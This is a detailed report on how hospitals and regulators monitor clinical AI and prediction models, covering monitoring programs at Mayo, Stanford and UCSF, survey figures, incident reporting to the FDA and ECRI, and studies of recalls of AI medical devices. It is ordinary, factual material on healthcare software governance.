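Some developers want software to report normal chest X-rays without a human reader and send the rest to radiologists. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) examine this plan in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. The plan is attractive because Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. British law currently forbids it because a human must sign each report. The company Oxipit has obtained a CE mark for software of this kind, which allows it to be sold in Europe.

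In published studies, software set up to separate normal from abnormal X-rays recognized more than 99% of the abnormal ones but only 28–67% of the normal ones. Radiologists would therefore still read at least a third of the normal X-rays. The results also depend on whether X-rays showing harmless signs of age or old disease count as normal, and researchers disagree about this.

When a radiologist reads every X-ray, a hospital can compare each report with the software's result, which is called a discrepancy audit. If nobody reads the X-rays that the software calls normal, this audit can't detect the cases it missed. A patient with a missed tumor has no reason to complain until symptoms appear or get worse, and Nash and colleagues expect incident reports to be too rare to replace the audit. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample instead.

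The sample of reread X-rays has to be large. Suppose the software reports 50,000 X-rays a year as normal, but 100 of them (0.2%) show something important. If radiologists reread 2% of the 50,000, or 1,000 X-rays, they will find an average of two missed abnormalities a year, and none in about one year in seven. If an update triples the error rate to 0.6%, the average rises to six. A hospital that investigates whenever it finds five or more will have a false alarm in about 5% of years when the error rate hasn't changed, and will overlook the tripled rate 29% of the time. Rereading 10% would make the change obvious but would require 5,000 readings a year.

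These figures apply only if the radiologists miss nothing, which is unlikely when only two in 1,000 X-rays are abnormal and they know that software has already cleared every one. A hospital could mix the sample, unlabelled, into the ordinary reading list so that radiologists don't know which X-rays the software has cleared. This would also address another concern that Nash and colleagues raise, that radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray may become less confident in recognizing one. The hospital could also add some X-rays with known abnormalities to measure how many the radiologists miss.

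## Who watches in a hospital and who can switch a model off

When a hospital's chart of sepsis alerts shows that the model has gone wrong, somebody has to decide whether to switch it off. Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, a nonprofit that studies medical device safety, told a conference in November 2026 that hospitals should settle who has this authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) divides the question into who can override the device on the spot, who can suspend it across a unit, and who can declare it safe to use again. A nurse can ignore one score in seconds, but suspending a model may affect hundreds of patients.

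Often nobody is clearly responsible for the larger decisions. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 experts, about half of them specialists in clinical software. When asked who should monitor models, many were unsure or named someone else. A machine-learning researcher thought monitoring was not a researcher's role, and others said hospital IT departments were too busy and doctors lacked the time and expertise. One interviewee had worked in an IT department whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. The error was discovered only because a researcher said the data made no sense.

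### From a signal to a decision

A hospital first needs an inventory of the models it runs. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that among American hospitals with predictive AI, 80% used models from their EHR vendor, 52% from other companies and 50% used models they had built themselves. No single department is likely to know about all of a hospital's models. If the inventory lists each model's inputs, a hospital that changes its creatinine test can look up which models to check.

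Each model also needs an owner. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes hospitals that share the job among a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. The Digital Medicine Society recommends one named steward, backed by a board. Three people together have more of the necessary knowledge, but a fault at night calls for one person who can act without convening the other two. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 74% of hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four groups. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check the same models. Having several groups helps if each has its own task, but if they all have the same task, each can assume that another is doing it.

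The owner then needs measures to track and a schedule for reviewing them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a clinical example in which senior clinicians and safety teams look at alert rates, clusters of overrides, IT complaints and near misses. They meet weekly or monthly, and also after any incident, sudden shift or software update. The extra reviews matter because many of the faults described so far began with an update.

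An action threshold is the level a measure must reach before someone acts. Having two is useful. A hospital might investigate the model when the share of patients with an alert leaves its normal range, and suspend it when a whole ward's blood results are missing. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) warns that thresholds also go out of date as models, data and policies change, so someone has to maintain them too.

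Staff also need a fallback for when the score is unavailable. *AI Application Operations* (2026) describes the runbook, a written guide common in software companies that lists the owner, the steps for assessing a fault and the fallback. For a sepsis model, the fallback might be the paper screening form nurses used before the model. Switching off the model is riskier than it looks if new nurses have never seen that form.

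A hospital can suspend a model for only some of its patients. Suppose a hospital has 500 patients and a lost drug code makes the scores of 50 of them too low. Switching the model off would prevent false reassurance about those 50, but it would also stop correct alerts for the other 450. If software can reliably identify the 50, it is better to withhold only their scores.

A rollback restores an earlier version of the model. This works if the new version caused the fault, but not if the laboratory changed its codes, because the old version would receive the same faulty inputs.

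Before the hospital uses the model again, someone has to find the fault, fix it and test the fix, and ideally someone else should approve the result. The hospital must also find the patients who received wrong scores and review their cases. For QRISK2, this took much longer than repairing the calculator.

*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) suggests "sunset" clauses for systems that nobody can monitor properly. Permission to use such a system would expire after a short period unless new tests supported it. A hospital could adopt the same rule and switch off any model that nobody had reviewed for a year. People who wanted to keep a model would have to show that it worked, but a useful model might be switched off just because a committee missed its review.

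### Mayo Clinic's Control Tower

Control Tower predicts which inpatients at two Mayo Clinic hospitals in Minnesota need palliative care, which relieves the symptoms of serious illness. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, 2024) describes how the team that built the model also monitored it. Four members took turns, a month at a time. The model's main developer was exempt because that person was responsible for any retraining.

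Whoever was on duty opened the monitoring page every Monday and Thursday. The Monday check caught weekend faults, and the Thursday check left time for repairs before the next weekend. The page compared the past two weeks' scores and each of the model's 126 inputs with the training data. It also showed how often each input was missing and how many predictions the model made each day. The page ranked inputs by their importance to the model, so the team could investigate shifts in the most important ones first.

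These checks showed an apparent decline in troponin tests. Doctors were still ordering the tests, but the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code that was not in the training data, so the model did not count them. The team linked the new code to the old input and did not have to retrain the model. A changed amiodarone code had caused the same kind of fault in Boston.

Faust lists 14 errors from 2019 to 2023. The troponin error is the only one in which data kept arriving but had changed meaning. The others were mostly outages, slow databases and broken connections. However, the list comes from emails between the data scientists and IT staff, so it probably overrepresents faults that are easy to notice.

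The team did not set a fixed limit for shifts in each input. Faust points out that one person may ignore a 5% shift that another thinks is urgent, and that a large shift in an unimportant input may not matter. So whoever noticed a shift emailed the others, and they decided together. This is sensible for four people who know the model well, but would be hard to hand over to a night-shift IT worker.

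A color-coded protocol determined what the team told clinicians:

| Stage | Example | Message to clinical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Everything works | No action needed |
| Green | The layout has changed | No action needed |
| Yellow | Scores are a day old | Use at your discretion |
| Red | One input is missing entirely | Do not use until fixed |

A red message is weaker than removing the score from the screen, because, like QRISK2's pop-up warnings, it works only if everyone reads it.

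Mayo's team also had no record of whether patients went on to receive palliative care, which was a large gap in its monitoring. The team had meant to collect this data, but doing so required a separate pipeline, and other work took priority. Faust advises retraining a model after a significant and sustained loss of performance, once any data faults have been ruled out. Without outcomes, the team could not check whether the predictions were still right and could only infer such a loss from shifts in the scores and inputs.

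Each check took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong. Two checks a week would take only 9 to 17 hours a year for one model, but 870 to 1,730 hours for 100 models, or up to about one full-time job, not counting time spent investigating faults. Building the monitoring page took another six months. A fault that began just after Thursday's check could go undetected until Monday, which could affect about 320,000 scores at an average of 80,000 predictions a day.

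When the hospital furloughed IT staff during the pandemic, faults that normally took a day to fix took up to a week.

### Stanford and UCSF

Stanford Health Care, Stanford University's hospital system, organizes its monitoring around what staff will do when an AI system fails. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) sets out three principles. The table applies them to a sepsis model, using invented examples.

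| Principle | What staff monitor | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Uptime, software errors and side effects of other IT changes | The laboratory feed stops, so the model runs without blood results |
| Performance | Accuracy as medical practice and data change | A new blood test replaces one that the model relies on, and its ranking of patients gets worse |
| Impact | Benefit to patients and clinicians | The alerts are correct, but nurses have already started treatment when they arrive |

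If a model passes the first two tests but fails the third, retraining won't help, and the hospital should change how staff use the alert or turn it off. Each Stanford monitoring plan therefore specifies the measures, when to review them, who must act when they change and what that person should do. Stanford uses the results to help decide whether to update, modify or retire a system.

In his talk *Trust but verify*, Stanford data scientist Timothy Keyes (2025) describes a language model that reads a patient's notes and recommends whether to book an appointment with a specialist, citing evidence from the chart. A clinician reviews each recommendation and decides whether to make the referral. The health record stores that decision, and the data science team tracks how often clinicians disagree with the model. If disagreement rises, the team looks for a cause, such as a change in how doctors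 write notes, and repairs the system. The same monitoring plan would suit a risk score.

Recording whether clinicians agree with a model's recommendations gives the hospital a steady stream of expert judgments at little extra cost. But clinicians often accept wrong advice, so a persuasive explanation from the model could keep disagreement low even as the model got worse. An occasional review by clinicians who can't see the recommendation would help detect such a decline.

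Stanford's software estimates how many of the claims in AI-written text have no support in the patient's chart. In one monthly report, an older model, GPT-4o mini, made unsupported claims far more often than the two other models in use, and the report led to a recommendation to replace it.

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) has concentrated on choosing what to measure. *IMPACC Monitoring* describes a process that UCSF first tried on AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from the conversation with a patient. Staff collected possible measures from published studies. A panel of clinicians, data scientists and other specialists then rated each from 1 to 9 for importance and feasibility. For measures that scored at least 7 for importance and at least 5 for feasibility, smaller groups worked out the data sources, samples and analysis.

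The feasibility rule keeps the hospital from adopting measures that nobody will collect, but it can also exclude the most informative measure. If the panel gave patient outcomes 9 for importance and 4 for feasibility, the hospital would not track them. Mayo's team similarly postponed its pipeline for tracking outcomes.

The three programs also divide the work differently. At Mayo, the people who built one model inspected its charts and discussed what they saw. Stanford writes down the response in advance and applies the same three principles to every system. At UCSF, a panel sets common measures for the whole health system. Mayo's approach is the easiest to start, but it relies on a small team staying in place. An interviewee in Owens and colleagues' study complained that junior engineers learn the systems and then leave for better-paid jobs.

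Stanford's approach depends on people agreeing about what counts as success, which Keyes and colleagues acknowledge is difficult in a large organization. For example, a finance department may judge a readmission model by how many beds it frees, while nurses may care more about how many phone calls it adds.

### A silent run before use

Running a model silently on live patients is the last chance to find faults before anyone relies on its scores. El Arab and colleagues found that researchers increasingly propose this as a step between development and clinical use but have not agreed on what it should involve.

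A silent run tests the live data feed, the number of alerts and the threshold. Because clinicians don't see the alerts, the hospital can also collect patient outcomes that the alerts haven't affected. But a silent run can't show how clinicians will react to the alerts, so a model may pass and still fail to improve care.

How long the run should last depends on the fault. An input that never arrives is visible on the first day, but accuracy takes much longer to measure. If a hospital has 20 sepsis cases a month and the model catches about 60% of them, the hospital needs about 92 cases, or four to five months of data, to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points.

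The hospital should decide beforehand what counts as a pass. Otherwise, a team that has worked on a model for two years may find reasons to accept a disappointing result. *AI Application Operations* describes this use of measures as a gate, where a new version either goes forward or is rolled back to the previous one. The same method works for updates and repairs. Clinicians keep seeing the old version's scores while the new one runs in the background, and the hospital can keep using the old version if the new one fails.

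If a model is good, some patients will deteriorate during a silent run while correct alerts sit unseen in a database. A long silent run is therefore easier to justify for a model that nobody has tested locally than for a small repair to one that has worked for years.

### How many hospitals monitor their models

The main figures for the United States come from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. In 2024, 51% of the surveyed hospitals (2,253) responded, usually through their chief information officer. Chang and colleagues, who work for the federal health department, weighted the answers to adjust for differences between the hospitals that responded and those that did not.

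Seventy-one percent of hospitals used predictive AI built into the health record. Of these, 58% monitored or evaluated all or most of their models after implementation, and 20% did so for some or a few. Another 18% answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% that said they did no monitoring.

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 58.1% of hospitals conducted monitoring in 2024. This appears to be the share that monitored all or most of their models; 79% did at least some monitoring. The 58.1% figure also excludes hospitals without predictive AI. About 41% of all hospitals both used predictive AI and monitored all or most of their models.

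The survey question probably makes monitoring look more thorough than it is. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the survey asked what proportion of a hospital's predictive AI had been evaluated with local data, including through monitoring after implementation. A hospital that checks a model once a year can therefore give the same answer as one that checks it twice a week. A chief medical informatics officer told Owens and colleagues that the institution had monitored nothing five years earlier, and that its first rule was to "just check it once a year at least".

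This may be why people who work in the field describe monitoring less positively than the survey does. Owens and colleagues found no well-funded, structured maintenance plans, even at large academic hospitals. They interviewed few people and recruited some of them through personal contacts, so they could easily have missed programs like Stanford's. But AMIA's *Scaling AI Monitoring in Clinical Care*, the summary of a conference panel, also states that few health systems have robust processes for continuous monitoring.

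Small hospitals are less likely to use predictive AI. In 2024, 59% of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds used it, compared with 80% of medium-sized hospitals and 96% of those with 400 beds or more. The gap between independent hospitals (37%) and members of a larger system (86%) was even wider. Medium and large hospitals were also more likely to test their models for accuracy and bias on their own patients.

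The survey first asked about monitoring in 2024, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. The share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. For 2025, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that 66% of 2,203 hospitals used predictive AI, including 57% that had it built into the health record. The share with built-in predictive AI was 71% the year before, and the drop may reflect a change in the questions or in who was counted rather than hospitals giving up models. The American Hospital Association (2026) has kept its questions on AI in the latest survey.

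### Who should do the work and pay for it

Hospitals want the companies that sell models to do more of the monitoring. In a letter to the FDA, the American Hospital Association (2025) argued that vendors must be responsible for keeping their tools sound, because hospitals can't easily find flaws in a model whose workings they can't see. It added that rural and other poorly funded hospitals may lack the staff to monitor AI, and that many have not adopted it as a result. The American College of Surgeons also wants vendors to do the monitoring, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication.

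Device makers told the FDA it should not impose new monitoring rules on everyone. AdvaMed, a trade group, said existing quality rules cover surveillance after sale. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves, carry less risk and may need no monitoring.

The argument about locked models is weak, because QRISK2 and Control Tower both went wrong through codes in the surrounding software, not changes to the models. A locked model may even be more exposed to such faults, since it can't adapt to them.

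The hospitals' association asked the FDA to exempt decision support tools that the law doesn't class as medical devices. Vendors would then have no duty to monitor these tools, and the hospitals with the fewest staff would be left to do it.

Neither the vendor nor the hospital can fully monitor a model alone. A vendor that can't see a hospital's records won't know that the laboratory has changed a test's code, and the hospital, which can see the change, may not know how much the model depends on that test. The vendor could reasonably supply the expected range of each input, a ranking of the inputs by importance and a warning before every update. The hospital would watch its own data and decide when to suspend the model.

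IHI says that most health systems are not yet staffed or funded for comprehensive monitoring, and that tracking outcomes such as deaths and readmissions is especially demanding. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* warns against treating this work as general IT overhead, because that can hide whether existing staff have time for it. A hospital that budgets for monitoring when it buys a model can decide whether the model is worth the total cost.

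### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits thousands of American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. It wrote the guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. The two organizations ask hospitals to set up formal AI governance and to monitor the quality of AI after deployment. CHAI had published a separate document, the *Responsible AI Guide* (2025), in March.

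The guidance was voluntary when it came out. The Joint Commission did not make it a condition of accreditation, but planned to follow it with playbooks and an optional certification. Hospitals with good monitoring can use the guidance to check for omissions, but it puts little pressure on hospitals that do no monitoring.

Hospital laboratories face stricter rules than prediction models do. One specialist Owens and colleagues interviewed pointed out that federal law requires each hospital laboratory to appoint a director, who is responsible for testing and oversight but can delegate the work. Inspectors visit, and the laboratory must check even FDA-approved tests locally. The specialist was working with colleagues to promote a similar system for AI, in which one person at every hospital would have to know which models were running and whether anyone was monitoring them. A rural hospital could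 hardly hire someone for a handful of models, so several hospitals might have to share one person.

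## Incident reports and recalls

A fault in a commercial model can affect every hospital that uses it, but each hospital sees only its own patients. Incident reports let hospitals, makers and regulators learn about faults found elsewhere. In the United States, reports about medical devices go to the FDA, and a serious fault can lead the maker to recall the device.

### From a nurse to the FDA

Suppose a man's blood pressure collapses, and his nurse notices that his predicted risk of death has fallen from 20% to 3%. She ignores the score and calls a doctor, and the man recovers. Her observation could reach the FDA in five steps:

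1. She files a report in the hospital's incident system.
2. The hospital's safety staff read it and ask the IT department to investigate.
3. The hospital sends a copy to a patient safety organization, which collects reports from many hospitals and looks for patterns.
4. The hospital tells the model's maker, which investigates the fault itself.
5. The maker sends the FDA a device report, which is a report of a death, serious injury or malfunction linked to a device.

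A nurse may see no reason to report an implausible score that did no harm. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* (Trujillo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 95% of the safety events documented in medical records are missing from official records. Device problems may also go unreported because staff don't realize that a device played a part or don't know how to report the problem, according to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*.

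If a clinician reports an implausible score, the hospital's IT department may find that a local data-mapping error caused it, fix the mapping and close the case. Another hospital with the same error will not hear about it. Federal law keeps reports to patient safety organizations confidential, which encourages hospitals to be frank, but these organizations don't have to pass the reports on to the model's maker or the FDA.

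Federal rules make only some reports compulsory:

| Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A death that a device may have caused or contributed to | FDA and maker | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to | Maker, or FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 working days |
| Maker | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 days |
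| Maker | An event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm | FDA | 5 working days |

The hospital has no duty to report the nurse's case, because nobody died or was seriously hurt. The maker would have a duty only if it learned of the fault and decided that a repeat could seriously harm someone. It might decide instead that the model had worked correctly on bad inputs. If the law doesn't class the model as a medical device, none of these duties apply. The nurse can report the case to the FDA herself through MedWatch, its voluntary reporting program.

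Reporting deadlines start on the day the hospital or manufacturer becomes aware of the event. A fault that nobody notices for three years, like the changed amiodarone code in Boston, can therefore go unreported without anyone missing a deadline.

### ECRI's reporting network

ECRI (2026) announced on August 25 that it had extended its Problem Reporting Network to errors and near misses involving AI. The network has taken reports on medical technology since 1972. It is free and confidential. It accepts reports on AI tools as well as AI-enabled devices, so a hospital could presumably use it to report problems with a risk score that the FDA doesn't regulate.

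ECRI says its clinical and engineering experts investigate every report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI sends a hazard report to those affected, such as makers, hospitals and regulators. The nurse's report can therefore avoid two of the obstacles, because the network accepts reports of errors that harmed nobody and ECRI, not the maker, decides whether to warn others.

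ECRI also runs a patient safety organization that has gathered more than 8 million reports, but it points out that nobody centrally tracks how often AI tools in healthcare give wrong outputs. In its survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% said they had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Another 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

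The survey is too small to estimate how common such errors are, and respondents encountered AI scribes more often than decision support built into the health record. The finding that a third of respondents were unsure whether they had seen a wrong output is more informative, because people responsible for safety can't report errors they don't recognize.

ECRI had begun to receive reports about AI by November, according to Health Data Management. There seem to be no published findings from these reports yet. Separately, ECRI has an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use.

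### MAUDE and its replacement

For decades the FDA has published device reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). In March 2026 the agency launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single database for drugs, vaccines, devices and other products, and planned to replace MAUDE with it in May. *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026), a guide for device makers dated June 4, describes MAUDE as already replaced.

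The new system changes how people find reports more than what the reports contain. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that manufacturers have the same reporting duties as before, although the FDA has dropped some of the codes they used to classify events. If the device section works like the one for drugs, new reports will appear almost immediately, and anyone will be able to sort and chart them, which MAUDE didn't allow. The firm expects more people to misread the data as a result.

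### What the reports on AI devices contain

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched FDA-cleared AI devices to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. Manufacturers had classified 91% of these reports as malfunctions, 9% as injuries and two as deaths.

These totals include every report about a device that uses AI, whether or not the AI was involved in the problem. A laboratory system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app (275 reports) accounted for 63% of the reports. Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices received more than 98% of the reports, but in their own table the four most reported product types account for only 82%.

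Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the same database in November 2024 for 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. They found 489 reports, about half as many, on 36 of the devices. The counts probably differ because of different device lists and different ways of matching reports to devices. The FDA's data don't yield a single agreed count of reports.

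Few of these reports concern tools like sepsis scores. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 78% of the AI devices the FDA has cleared are for radiology.

Reports filed between January 2015 and October 2021 include 266 on devices whose approval documents or marketing showed that they used machine learning. In 218 of these (82%), the main problem was getting data into the device. In 203 of the 218, the device captured no data at all, usually because of a mechanical or electrical failure. A single model of mammography machine accounted for most of them. Only the other 15 described data that arrived with errors, a problem closer to the mapping errors behind QRISK2. Of all 266 reports, 25 described an algorithm that gave a wrong result.

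Another 18 reports (7%) were about how people used the device. Ten of these involved harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 reports about faults in the device. This comparison can mislead, because people may be less likely to report their own mistakes if nobody was hurt.

Many reports lack details an investigator would need. In the reports that Babic and colleagues studied, the location of the event was always missing. The date was missing in 32%, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing in 30%, compared with 13%. Manufacturers often can't supply these details later. In one case involving its glucose meter, DarioHealth noted that the user had refused to help it troubleshoot.

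A report with little information can still concern a serious fault. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found 18 AI devices with a report or safety notice coded as "insufficient information". Makers had recalled nine of the devices.

### Categories that don't fit

The three main types of event in MAUDE are malfunction, injury and death. Both deaths that Babic and colleagues found involved users of the glucose meter, and neither family blamed the meter. In one case, a husband mentioned his wife's death when he contacted the company, and a record of that contact became a death report.

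In another case, a patient had a negative result from a HeartFlow Analysis in January 2019. The analysis uses a CT scan to estimate whether narrowed arteries are restricting blood flow to the heart. The patient later developed serious chest pain, a further scan showed that the result had been wrong, and doctors urgently referred the patient for a heart procedure. HeartFlow reported an injury, then found that an analyst, not the software, had made the mistake.

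Babic and colleagues therefore think "injury" was the wrong category. But by their account, the FDA's rules cover events in which user error was a factor. The hospital also needed a correct result and got a wrong one from a process that included both software and a person. If manufacturers left out every case involving human error, the database would omit many of the faults hospitals most need to know about.

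More detailed codes don't solve the problem. Regulators in several countries share a list of device problems with 27 top-level categories. The nurse's wrong-way score could go under "output", because the number was wrong, or under "computer software". If a mapping error was the cause, "communication" or "compatibility" would also fit, and a maker that blamed the hospital might choose "usage". Five hospitals could report the same fault under five codes, and a search for any one code would find only one case.

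The list has no obvious place for drift, or for a model that works badly in one group of patients. Babic and colleagues argue that such problems often appear only in data on many patients, while the reporting system records one event at a time.

### Why a missed prediction rarely becomes a report

The FDA's rules define a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended. But one patient's outcome can't show that a predicted risk was wrong, so Babic and colleagues argue that nobody can identify this kind of malfunction from a single case.

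A fault is even harder to recognize when the model misses a patient. In the Boston study of the Epic Sepsis Model, 399 of 1,049 septic patients (38%) had no alert before onset. If a mapping error had raised the share to 45%, the model would have missed about 73 more patients, and nothing would have distinguished them from the 399 it would have missed anyway. A doctor investigating any one of these cases could reasonably attribute it to the model's known tendency to miss some sepsis cases.

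If anyone writes an incident report about such a patient, it will probably concern a late antibiotic rather than the missing alert.

Babic and colleagues describe another reason failures go unreported. Doctors may stop looking at a triage tool that doesn't help them. They don't think of uselessness as a malfunction, so they don't report it, and neither the maker nor the FDA learns that the tool has failed.

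### Counts without a denominator

Even complete reports would not show how often a device fails, because the database doesn't record how often people use the device. Suppose one device has 40 reports from a million uses and another has five from 10,000. The second fails more than 12 times as often, despite having fewer reports.

The number of reports also depends on how readily people file them. If staff report 5% of 200 faults a year, the FDA gets ten reports. A training session that raises the share to 10% doubles that number without any change in the device. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two most reported products may have makers who are unusually diligent about reporting.

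Some makers can also file one summary covering several malfunctions, so a single database entry can represent many events. Of the 903 AI devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 552 were eligible for summary reporting.

Counts of incident reports are unreliable for comparisons over time. The Reuters special report *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* discusses TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. In the roughly three years before its maker added AI in 2021, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. More reports since then would be a good reason to investigate, but they wouldn't prove that the AI had made surgery more dangerous. Surgeons may have used the system more often, or become quicker to report problems once they knew it used AI.

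### Recalls

A recall is a maker's correction or removal of a product that breaks FDA rules. For software, it often means installing a corrected version.

For *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024. The table compares their results with those of the two other teams.

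| | AI devices studied | Devices recalled | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | Not given |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Median of 458 days from authorization |

The 60 devices in the study by Lee and colleagues had 182 recalls. The study counted a recall once for each device it covered, so a fault shared by three scanners counts three times. Makers attributed 109 of the recalls to errors in diagnosis or measurement and 44 to delay or loss of function. Most of the rest were for physical or biochemical hazards. The devices came to market through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The share of recalls within the first year was about twice as high as for all 510(k) devices. At the end of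 the study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the figures. The three teams' counts differ, which shows how hard it is to match recalls to AI devices, but all three found that makers had recalled about one device in 20.

### Does missing clinical validation lead to recalls?

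The 510(k) route doesn't require a maker to test its device on patients in advance. After adjusting for company type, clearance period and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for others (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for those from private ones.

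The link between validation and fewer recalls is plausible, because testing a device on patients might reveal a fault before it goes on sale. However, Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether the product included hardware. A CT scanner has motors, tables and cooling systems that can fail, and makers may be less likely to report a clinical study for a new scanner than for a new diagnostic program. Scanners would then have more recalls and less validation, even if validation did nothing to prevent recalls.

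Ren and colleagues did take hardware into account, and found that makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a device but only 2.1% of standalone programs. Their raw figures for validation were similar to those of Lee and colleagues, with recalls of 7.8% of devices that had no clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap shrank once the model included hardware and other factors. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and both estimates were very uncertain. Even without this link, there is a case for clinical testing, because a study also shows whether a device works.

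The figure for standalone programs may be low partly because makers can fix errors through software updates that they don't label as recalls, which Lee and colleagues could not count. If a company corrects a faulty risk score in a routine update, the error does not appear in the recall database, and a hospital may never learn that its earlier scores were wrong.

Ren and colleagues also conclude that usage problems were the most frequent trigger for recalls, but their data don't establish this because they coded problems from device reports and safety notices, not from the recalls themselves. The counts were also close, with usage problems on file for 12 recalled devices, software problems for 11 and output problems for 10.

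### Recalls for implausible outputs

Lin and colleagues list the reasons for recalls of 40 AI devices. Many of the reasons have nothing to do with AI, such as a probe handle that might crack. None clearly involves a risk score, but some faults showed clinicians implausible information. Makers recalled one product because it displayed the wrong default reference ranges, and another because it might bring up a different patient when a clinician compared scans.

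A wrong reference range can mislead even when the measurement is correct. Suppose a patient's sodium is 128 mmol/L, below the normal range of about 135 to 145. If the software shows a range of 125 to 145 beside the result, the result appears normal. Checks on the sodium value would miss the error because it is in the displayed range.

Two other products were recalled because they might show images flipped left to right. In a flipped chest image, a radiologist would probably notice the heart on the wrong side, since only about one person in 10,000 has a heart there. A brain looks much the same either way around, so a flipped scan could show a tumor on the left when it is on the right, and nothing in the image itself would look odd. A marker for left and right helps only if the software doesn't flip the marker too.

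According to Patsnap, a device report alleged that Sonio Detect, an AI program for prenatal ultrasound, had mislabeled fetal structures and matched them to the wrong body parts. Its owner, Samsung Medison, replied that the report did not indicate a safety issue and that the FDA had not asked for any action. An outsider can't tell from these accounts whether the alleged error happened once or regularly.

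### What only a report can reveal

Incident reports are a poor basis for statistics, but they can reveal faults that no one has designed a check for. The WAVE Clinical Platform lets staff monitor patients' heart rates and alarms remotely. Babic and colleagues found only two reports about it, both describing emergency alerts that had not reached the right people. A chart of the alerts sent might have looked normal, but the person expecting an alert could notice that it hadn't arrived.

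Sometimes the output is right and the user misunderstands it. Five device reports concerned people whose home heart monitor had shown a normal rhythm while they were having a heart attack. The monitor detects irregular rhythms, and a heart attack can leave the rhythm normal. One user took the result to mean that nothing was wrong and delayed going to the hospital. Comparing the monitor's results with a cardiologist's readings of the same recordings would not have revealed this problem.

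Reports can also help identify devices that need a closer look. Makers had recalled 14 of the 36 devices for which Lin and colleagues found reports, but only 26 of the 655 without any. Some reports may have come after the recalls, so the difference doesn't show that reports prompted the recalls. Reports also miss many problems, since 26 of the 40 recalled devices had none. Ren and colleagues found neither a device report nor a safety notice from any of 18 European countries for 22 of their 43 recalled devices. Either makers discovered many of these faults themselves, or the researchers' searches missed some reports.

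Unlike the FDA, a hospital has the logs to look for other cases like the one the nurse reported. If the software saves the score, the inputs and the model version when she presses a "report" button, the IT department can search for every other patient whose blood pressure fell sharply while the predicted risk of death went down. Suppose it finds 60 such patients among 3,000 whose blood pressure fell sharply. The hospital then has a rate, 2%, and a list of patients whose care to review. The nurse's report also gives it a new plausibility rule to run on future scores.

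## What regulators require after a model is on sale

Regulators can require a model's maker to look for faults, rather than rely on incident reports from people who happen to notice them. In the United States, these requirements apply only to software that the FDA treats as a medical device, which excludes many prediction models.

### Which models count as devices

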